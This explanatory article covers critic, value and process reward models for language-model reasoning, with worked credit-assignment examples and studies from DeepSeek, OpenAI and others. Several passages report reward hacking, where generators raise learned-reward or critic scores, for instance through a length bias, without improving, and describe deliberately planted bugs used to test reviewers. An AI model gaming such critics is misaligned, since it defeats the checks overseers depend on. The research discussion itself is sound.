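# Critic models for language-model reasoning: can a large separate critic solve credit assignment?

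## What is a critic model, and what is the credit assignment problem?

A critic model judges the output of a language model. Some critics describe in words what is wrong with an answer. Others estimate the probability that an unfinished attempt will succeed. Developers use critics to check answers, pick the best of several, and train the model being judged. This last use raises the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had this problem long before language models existed. It matters more now because language models write very long chains of reasoning and often receive a reward only at the end.

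### From one reward to a change in the model

Papers usually call the language model being judged the actor or the policy; "generator" is a plainer word. A generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from probabilities that it computes from the problem and everything it has written so far. A generator trained to reason writes intermediate steps, such as a line of algebra or a check, before it commits to an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts the length of this reasoning at around 500 tokens for an easy school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem.

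Training runs in a loop. The generator attempts a problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and the attempt earns a terminal reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing before the end. The training procedure then adjusts the generator's parameters so that some of the tokens it wrote become more likely next time and others less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual rule as an average over tokens:

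change in parameters ∝ average of [ A × ∇ log π(token | text so far) ]

In this formula, π is the probability that the generator gave to the token, and the ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of A sets how large the change is. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that training methods for language models differ mainly in how they calculate A.

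When an attempt receives only a single 1 or 0, the simplest approach is to give every token in it the same number. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a paper from Meta, argues that this ignores which steps contributed to the result, so training updates the whole attempt even though only one step may have been at fault.

### Value, advantage and a worked example

Suppose someone stops an attempt after a given step and has the same generator finish it many times. The share of those continuations that reach the right answer is the value, V, of the partial attempt. Formally, V(s) = E[R | s], the expected final reward R given the text s so far. When the reward is 1 or 0, this is the chance of success.

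The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

A = V(after the step) − V(before it)

The value before a step is an average over all the steps the generator might write next, weighted by how likely each one is. An advantage of zero therefore means the step was as good as the generator's average step at that point.

An invented example shows how this works. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The right answer is 40. A generator that solves this problem three times in ten writes the following:

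1. Count the numbers divisible by 2 or by 5, and subtract that count from 100.
2. The number 7, for instance, is one of those to be counted.
3. There are 50 numbers divisible by 2 and 20 divisible by 5, so 70 are divisible by 2 or by 5.
4. The answer is 100 − 70 = 30.

The first step is a useful insight and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. The second is true but doesn't help, so the chance stays at 0.5. The third counts the multiples of 10 twice, which lowers the chance to 0.1 rather than 0 because the generator might still notice the mistake. The fourth states a wrong answer, so the chance falls to 0.

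The advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.1. They sum to −0.3, which is the terminal reward of 0 minus the generator's expected reward of 0.3 at the start. The sum always equals this difference because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The advantages therefore divide the gap between actual and expected reward among the steps, and here most of the blame goes to the double count.

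### What GRPO and PPO make of the same attempt

The training procedure doesn't have these values, so it has to estimate them or do without. A common first step is to subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward. Success on a problem that the generator solves nine times in ten then counts for only +0.1. This reduces the noise in training, and it doesn't change the average direction of learning as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token being judged.

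GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets its baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, sampled 64 attempts per question, scored each one, and subtracted the group's average score. Every token in an attempt receives the same result. If the group average in the example is 0.3, every token of the failed attempt gets −0.3, those of the insight included, and every token of a successful attempt gets +0.7. (The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns −0.3 into about −0.65. Some later accounts leave this out.)

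GRPO penalises the insight when an attempt fails, but this error averages out over many attempts. Half of the attempts that open with the insight succeed and half fail, so its tokens receive +0.7 half the time and −0.3 the other half. The average is +0.2, exactly the advantage of the step. The idle remark also averages +0.2, but so does the generator's typical alternative at that point, and equal pushes on all the alternatives cancel. The error is in the signal from a single attempt. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes the resulting conflict, in which two attempts share the same good opening but only one ends right, so the shared steps receive opposite signals.

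GRPO compensates for this noise with more samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run it with far more attempts per problem than older methods need. By the same arithmetic, a critic that predicted the generator's true values exactly would reduce the number of attempts needed but would not change what the generator learns. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that adding a generator's own step-by-step advantages to its reward produces the same update as the terminal reward alone. Needing fewer attempts can still be a large gain when attempts are long or successes are rare.

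Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, usually computes advantages using a learned value model. At each token, the value model predicts the final reward from the text so far, and it is trained to minimize the squared error of that prediction. PPO also discourages large updates by removing the incentive to move a token's probability outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. The original experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. When researchers applied PPO to language models, the value model was typically a copy of the language model with its output layer changed to return one number.

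A setting called λ, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how much PPO relies on the value model. At λ = 0, the advantage is the predicted value after the step minus the predicted value before it, so the credit for every step except the last depends entirely on the value model. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual terminal reward minus the predicted value before the step. The table applies both settings to the example, assuming that the value model is perfectly accurate and that each step counts as one unit.

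| Step | Chance before | Chance after | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2. Idle remark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3. Error | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 4. Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Even with a perfect value model, the insight receives −0.3 in the λ = 1 column and the harmless remark gets less credit than under GRPO, because credit at this setting is correct only on average. Half of all continuations from the remark succeed and earn it +0.5, and half fail and earn it −0.5, so its mean credit is 0, the correct value. At λ = 0 the credit is correct in every attempt if the value model is correct, but otherwise training passes the value model's errors on to the language model. Venkatraman and colleagues, who work mostly at Mistral, advise against low settings for language models for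 this reason and keep λ at 1 in all their experiments. A critic can therefore be rough if it only supplies a baseline, but it has to be accurate to identify the faulty step in a single attempt.

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the generator, so it takes substantial memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. Much of the field has since moved to methods without a critic. The strong results of these methods led Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) to question in *VinePPO* how much learned value models contribute in practice.

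### Two kinds of critic

The two kinds of critic are the value model and the critique model, which writes an explanation of what is wrong with an output and often where. Given the four steps above, a good critique model would write that step 3 counts the multiples of 10 twice and that the correct total is 60. A good value model would return 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

Researchers use "critic" for both value functions and language models that judge reasoning, often without specifying which they mean. Venkatraman and colleagues use it to mean a value function. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training data for step-by-step judges, uses "critic models" for language models prompted to assess whether each step is correct.

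A critique depends only on the text, while a value also depends on the generator that will continue it. The double count is an error no matter which model wrote it, but a stronger generator given the first three steps might notice it nine times in ten, and the value after step 3 would then be 0.9 instead of 0.1. Setlur and colleagues show that if the model finishing the attempts can succeed from any point, the chance of success is the same before and after every step. All advantages are then near zero and don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

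Critique models and value models also differ in their inputs. A critique model can be given the finished attempt, including any wrong answer, while a value model that serves as a baseline must evaluate each point from what came before it. Venkatraman and colleagues allow the value model extra information, such as a reference solution, but not later tokens from the same attempt, because those may depend on the token being evaluated and would bias the training.

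The process reward model falls between the two and scores every step of an attempt. The name is used for two different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model of whether each step is correct, and notes that other papers use the name for models that behave like value functions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses it in the second sense, defining the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model estimate whether a step is "useful or correct", though these are different properties.

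### A correct step and a step that helped

The idle remark in the example is correct but contributed nothing, and a judge that scores only correctness would give it full marks. Training on such scores can teach a model to write more remarks like it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, when they trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer was right, each sentence of reasoning earned +1 if the text supported it and −1 if not. The models began to produce sentences that were correct but added no information, so the researchers penalized correct sentences that kept returning to the same earlier one. Removing that penalty lowered the average answer score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model modestly, from 62.3 to 61.1, though a separate penalty on literal repetition stayed in place.

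A correct step can even lower the chance of success. If the generator had started by proposing to write out all hundred numbers and cross off the wrong ones, the logic would have been sound. But a generator that tends to lose its place in long lists would then have been less likely to reach the right answer.

A flawed step can also precede a right answer, because later reasoning repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to mark a step incorrect if the rest of the attempt had to fix it, regardless of the final answer. Setlur and colleagues argue that correctness is the wrong target for step rewards, since a generator may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution. They would instead reward progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success.

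Step 4 is hard to label as correct or incorrect because its subtraction, 100 − 70 = 30, is sound but the answer is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that steps after an error inherit it, so their own correctness is no longer well defined. It therefore labels whole prefixes of an attempt instead of single steps. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise train their model to find only the first error. Value, however, is still well defined after an error. Step 4 removed the remaining one-in-ten chance of recovery, so its advantage is −0.1.

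*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, suggests that the distinction between value and correctness matters in practice, especially for locating errors. The team labelled the same 860,000 attempts in two ways and trained a process reward model on each set of labels. One set measured value by sampling continuations and checking whether they reached the right answer. For the other, a large language model judged whether each step was correct. The model trained on correctness labels was better at finding the first wrong step, scoring 46.5 against 40.1. The model trained on value labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, scoring 65.9 against 65.3.

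Zhang's 2026 survey calls process reward models a credit assignment mechanism without qualification. That is right for models that estimate value, but others score correctness. Because errors usually lower the chance of success, a correctness score is often good evidence about credit, but it still has to be converted into credit. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) tries to do this with hand-set deductions for attempts that end in a right answer: 0.05 for a correct but routine computation, 0.25 for needless backtracking from correct work, and 0.40 for an invalid step.

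### Why agents make the problem harder

An agent is a generator that acts over many turns. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Zhang's survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 shows that research attention has shifted towards agents. Of the 56 papers that directly change how the training signal reaches individual actions, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning alone, and 4 with groups of agents.

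One reason is that attempts are long. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the attempt fails, a uniform advantage gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it. The actions also vary more than lines of algebra do. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin the attempt, while an awkward output format does no harm. Zhang argues that only a few choices are decisive, and that they can often be recognised only in hindsight.

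The methods that work for mathematics are also harder to apply to web tasks. Estimating a value by sampling requires returning to the same point many times, which is easy with a text but hard with a website that has changed since the last visit. Judging the correctness of each step is hard too, because whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns.

The survey includes a small proof that applies to any critic that reads only the transcript. Suppose the records show an agent sometimes choosing action 0 and sometimes action 1, always with success, and that a hidden fact about the environment determined each choice. These records fit two different worlds, one where action 1 would do better on average than action 0 and one where it would do worse. A critic therefore cannot determine from the records alone whether the action deserves credit or blame, however large the critic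 is. Finding out would require restoring the environment to the moment before the choice and trying both actions.

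## Why might the critic matter more than the generator?

The strong claim for critics is that improving them would now help reasoning more than improving generators would. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an early 2025 essay on the research forum LessWrong, makes a version of this claim. It divides intellectual work between a "thought generator", which proposes ideas, and a "thought assessor", which deliberately evaluates them. It argues that language models have no specialised assessor, and that improving the generator alone brings diminishing returns on problems where each step depends on the last.

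A commenter on the essay *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite deepseek and o3* argues that an assessor could matter so much because someone who works on a problem for a month will take many wrong steps, but these barely affect the result if the person reliably catches them. Other commenters doubted that an assessor would be unusually hard to build. The essay's author conceded that the two-part model rests on a shaky foundation, a view of the brain that the essay doesn't defend. Models have also improved at long reasoning much faster than the essay forecast.

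The argument for the strong claim has four premises:

1. Finding an error is easier than avoiding it.
2. Generators already produce good steps some of the time, so the shortage is in recognising them.
3. A single reward at the end of an attempt wastes most of what the attempt could teach.
4. A critic that reasons improves as language models improve, while a fixed update rule such as GRPO's does not.

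Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. A critic can pick the best of several answers if it can tell good from bad and the generator sometimes gets the answer right. It can speed up training if the terminal reward leaves information unused and the critic is accurate enough to recover it. Only the conclusion that critics will become more important than generators, in both training and use, needs all four premises.

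### Is an error easier to find than to avoid?

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that aren't. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. These last two examples support exact checkers more than learned critics, because it is the key or the tests that make checking easy.

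Long chains of reasoning also make it harder for a critic to accept correct solutions. It can reject a wrong 50-step solution by finding one error, but to accept a correct one it must avoid a false alarm on every step. A critic that wrongly flags 2% of good steps would reject 64% of flawless 50-step solutions.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested error-finding on tasks that people find easy. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. About 70% had wrong final answers. For four of the five tasks, at least three non-experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a bracket-matching task, a program did most of this work.

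The researchers then asked five language models to name the first wrong step or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. Asking for a verdict on each step, instead of one on the whole solution, made the models considerably worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes. The researchers suspect this happened because each extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that newer models still struggled to locate errors in students' work, even when given the correct solution. Training models to critique or judge answers helps more. OpenAI had already trained models to critique summaries in 2022, and in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether their own mathematical solutions were right. When tested on another model's solutions,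 a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. Training the same model to solve problems instead raised that accuracy only to 46.0%.

This suggests that judging is partly a separate skill from solving problems. The separation was weaker in the largest model tested (7 billion parameters), where training on solving raised judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on judging did (69.5%).

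### Do generators already produce the good steps?

In a second experiment, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first error was. The model kept everything before that step, made up to eight attempts to replace the step with a different one, using more randomness, and then finished the solution. As a control, they had it restart from a random step instead.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true error location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true error location |
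|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The last column exists because some solutions contain an error and still reach the right answer. Knowing the error's location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as a random restart. So PaLM 2 could often write a better step but didn't identify where one was needed. This is good evidence that recognizing errors was a bottleneck in 2023, though not the only one, because 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with a perfect error location. Some of those solutions may have contained a later error that another round of correction would have fixed.

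In simulations, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once the error location was right 60–70% of the time. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to find errors, testing it each time on a task it hadn't trained on. It beat the large model on four of the five tasks when the large model gave one verdict per solution. But the small model's best score was 37.7%, far below the 60–70% needed, and the large model did much better on two tasks when it judged step by step.

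Later work with trained critics produced larger gains. *Generative Verifiers* describes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The generator stayed fixed, and the critic picked the best of 32 attempts. This raised the share of problems solved from 73.0% to 93.4% on grade-school mathematics and from 5.0% to 45.3% on two algorithmic tasks. The generator evidently produced some right answers to many problems it usually got wrong.

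The gap can be much smaller for a stronger generator. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives results for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. A single attempt was right 79.8% of the time. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect critic choosing among them would gain about ten percentage points. But taking the most common answer scored 86.7%, only one problem fewer than a perfect critic would get. On the remaining three problems, none of the 64 attempts was right, so no critic could have picked a correct answer.

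Those three problems show the limit of the premise, since a critic can't reward a step that the generator never writes. Similarly, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that R1's training can move the right answer to first place if it is already among the model's 15 most probable answers. A critique model could write out a missing step, but it would then be doing the generator's work and would need the generator's ability to do it.

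### How much does a single reward waste?

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information. In DeepSeek's training, that bit had to cover every token in an attempt, and attempts could run to 32,768 tokens in the first part of training and 65,536 later. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no usable information. With DeepSeek's group size of 16, this happens 85% of the time on a problem that the generator solves once in a hundred attempts. A good critic could still identify which failed attempt came closest to succeeding.

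Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the case for value functions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions on a long task, and that it learns nothing until it submits a solution. A value function removes some of this delay. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly, a model might conclude after a thousand steps that its approach to a proof is unpromising. Training could then penalise choosing that approach long before the model produces an answer.

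Sutskever also suggested that people rely on something similar. A teenager learning to drive senses immediately how well it is going, without a score from a teacher. But he claimed less than the LessWrong essay does. In his view, a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but training could achieve the same results without one, "just more slowly". He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He offered arguments and analogies, not experiments. His narrower claim is consistent with the arithmetic of advantages, in which even perfect values only reduce the number of attempts needed.

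Training without a critic also wastes less than it appears to. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how the probability of each token changed after a GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one their attempt's advantage would suggest. This happens because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one token also changes others:

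change in log π(token j) ≈ (η/N) × Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

The sum runs over all N tokens in the update, including j itself. Aₖ is the advantage of token k, gₖ is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that token's probability, and η is the step size. The product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is large when raising one token's probability also raises the other's. Cheng and colleagues found that this happens mainly when the same token appears in two places and the generator's prediction was uncertain in both.

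When right and wrong attempts share an uncertain token, their opposite pushes on it therefore largely cancel, while a token that appears mostly in right attempts keeps its positive push. To check whether this picks out useful tokens, the researchers estimated token values by sampling continuations. Tokens that training made more likely had higher values on average than those it made less likely, in both right and wrong attempts. Training also improved when the researchers kept attempts at the same problem together in one update, which gives the pushes more chance to cancel.

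Two other papers study credit assignment within the generator. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that the ordinary calculation of parameter changes already carries an approximate value signal back to earlier tokens. *VIMPO* (2026) derives token-level advantages from a value function implied by the generator's probabilities, without a separate critic.

The premise is therefore right about single attempts but overstated for training as a whole, at least on problems that the generator solves only some of the time.

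### Do critics improve as models improve?

GRPO's formula stays the same however capable the generator becomes, but a language model that evaluates reasoning might use all its knowledge to work out what went wrong. This is the hope behind deliberative credit assignment, a proposal to have a language model reason about which parts of an attempt to reward.

The evidence favours critics that reason. *Generative Verifiers* reports that its critic improved with model size and with more computation per verdict. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that value models which return a number in one pass do not improve reliably with size. Its own value model, which reasons in words before giving an estimate, was more accurate than these models and led to better training.

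In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems lowered its accuracy as a judge from 59.8% to 55.2%. A better generator may thus be a worse critic unless it is also trained to judge. The premise also makes an uneven comparison between an improving critic and a fixed update rule. The generator improves too, which gives the same rule better attempts to learn from.

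### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved without a learned critic

The best-known evidence against the strong claim is DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, its first reasoning model. Programs calculated the model's two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began writing longer attempts, checking its work and trying alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly. Some of that checking may be superficial. Chen and colleagues cite later analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer.

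*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the generator could raise its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the process. The final R1 model was trained with reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use of the preference-based reward could lead to hacking.

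DeepSeek also tried process reward models and tree search and abandoned both, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and it concluded that learned step rewards would lead to reward hacking. Monte Carlo tree search uses a value model to decide which of many continuations to pursue, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough value model.

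DeepSeek also objected to value models because reasoning models often revise what they wrote, which makes an unfinished attempt a poor guide to its final reward. It compared PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, a common default, but nearly as well with λ at 1.0, where the value model supplies only a baseline. The harm therefore seems to have come from relying on the value model's estimates at intermediate steps.

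When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts, including the difficulty of learning values across so many possible attempts, Sutskever answered that they showed "lack of faith in deep learning". He said the task might be difficult, but deep learning could do it. DeepSeek's results show only that the critics it built in 2024 were not accurate enough, so he could still be right about a better one.

Some later results support his optimism. *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into training. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) still describes training without a critic as the prevailing approach, but it reports success with a critic that was trained beforehand to predict outcomes and then kept fixed. This critic supplied both the reward and the baseline, and the generator matched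 one trained by PPO with correct-answer labels. The researchers had to correct the critic's scores and reduce them to pass or fail so that the generator could not exploit the critic's length bias.

R1-Zero's success also depended on having exact checkers. DeepSeek compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran programs against tests. It left proofs out of the training data because their correctness was hard to determine. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, removes that obstacle. Where such checkers exist, a learned critic isn't needed to judge correctness. It could still help with credit assignment, because a proof assistant will accept a valid step that doesn't help complete the proof. The case for critics is strongest in work without an answer key, tests or a formal language, where a learned judge may be the only option.

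### From "critics help" to "the critic matters more"

Even if all four premises are true, the strong claim doesn't follow, because none of them compares the benefit of a better critic with that of a better generator. We can compare the two with a simple calculation. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and every one must be right. The critic accepts all good steps and catches most bad ones, and the generator retries a step whenever the critic catches an error. The table shows the chance that all 50 accepted steps are right.

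| Generator's chance of a good step | No critic | Critic misses 10% of bad steps | Critic misses 1% of bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.9% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 58% | 95% |

The commenter on LessWrong was right that catching errors reliably can make up for making many of them. With a critic that misses 1% of bad steps, a generator that is wrong half the time solves most of these problems. But starting from 0.9%, a better generator helps about as much as a better critic. The odds that an accepted step is bad equal the generator's odds of writing a bad step multiplied by the critic's miss rate, so halving either has the same effect. The critic matters more only if its errors are easier to reduce. Real critics also reject good steps and may miss the errors the generator tends to make, which would weaken the case for relying on them.

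Chen and colleagues came close to directly comparing training a generator with training a critic. They trained two copies of each model on the same problems for the same number of updates, one only to solve the problems and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They then tested both copies on solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Average tokens, trained to solve | Average tokens, trained to judge |
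|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training a model to judge solutions improved its accuracy at solving problems about as much as training it to solve them did, and the resulting solutions were much shorter. This is striking support for the value of criticism, but the averages hide differences. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge. The critic was also the generator itself, trained on labels from an exact checker. Training one model to both solve and judge gave the best results.

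## How well do trained critics find errors in code and text?

A critic can assign blame only for errors it finds. The 50-step calculation assumed a critic that accepts every good step and misses at most one bad step in ten. Tests on summaries and computer programs, where people can check a critic's claims, show how far trained critics fall short of that standard.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The models learned by imitating human-written examples. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw, and describe the flaw, so whatever knowledge it could use to write summaries was also available for critiquing them.

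The main experiment tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Paid labellers read a summary and listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing honest work, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Labellers who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers without critiques, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the number of serious ones rose too.

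People might report more flaws because they believe false critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew which flaw they had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the reported flaws were real, and accepted 71% of those found with help and 73% of those found without. The help made people more thorough with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with help, though, they missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, on a task that the researchers describe as not very hard for humans.

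Larger models wrote better summaries, whose flaws were harder to find, but they were still more successful than small models at criticising their own work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, reports that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. If that held generally, it would support the strong claim for critics. But Saunders and colleagues found the trend less clear on four artificial tasks with exact answers, such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and they had "no strong reason" to think it was fundamental.

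The study also compared how well the model wrote critiques with how well it told good outputs from bad ones, which is called discrimination. The researchers drew two summaries from the generator and chose between them in two ways. For discrimination, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For critiques, the model criticised both summaries, people rated how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers took the summary with the less serious flaw. Discrimination picked better summaries, and its lead did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI took this to mean that models can detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words.

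Saunders and colleagues raise a less striking explanation, that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor without detecting any particular flaw. Critiques also did better than discrimination on two of the artificial tasks. Whatever its cause, the gap matters for credit assignment because a verdict without a reason can lower the score of a whole attempt but doesn't show which step to blame.

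### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and reviewed Python code that ChatGPT had written. They built it in five steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. They had an existing critic at hand and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three tries.
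2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed anything serious, complained about trifles or invented problems, and they ranked the critiques overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. PPO trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
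5. At the time of review, a search generated 28 samples for each program and chose the best-scoring critique.

The inserted bugs make critics easier to judge, because a rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't tell what a critique has missed and may be unable to check an obscure claim. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

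The search in the last step forced the critic to quote passages of the code, each of which it then had to comment on. It ranked the candidates by

score = r + k × n

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages, and k is a setting that the developers choose. A higher k produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also make more false claims. The standard version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

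### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

In one example from the paper, a function was supposed to open files only if they were inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, which would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this security hole and recommended comparing the paths properly. Its review also criticized the code for opening the file only for reading, though the task hadn't mentioned any other use.

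CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and more than ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues plot these detection rates but do not give the numbers. They estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match a version of CriticGPT that does not use search. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. But they wrote fewer comments than the models, and some were unfamiliar with the libraries involved.

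Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers ran a second test on natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. A contractor had already noticed each of these bugs, so the test left out bugs that people overlook. Contractors who didn't know where a critique came from had the following preferences.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
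| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

The best-known result is a 63% preference rate, which two sources report for different comparisons. The paper's abstract gives it as how often contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to produce almost the same result. Neither figure is a detection rate, since a critique could be preferred for being clearer or less petty, and 50% would have meant no preference.

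The models reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so less than the models but more than people working alone. They started from its critique and often deleted comments, but rarely added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims, so they mainly helped by filtering the critic's output.

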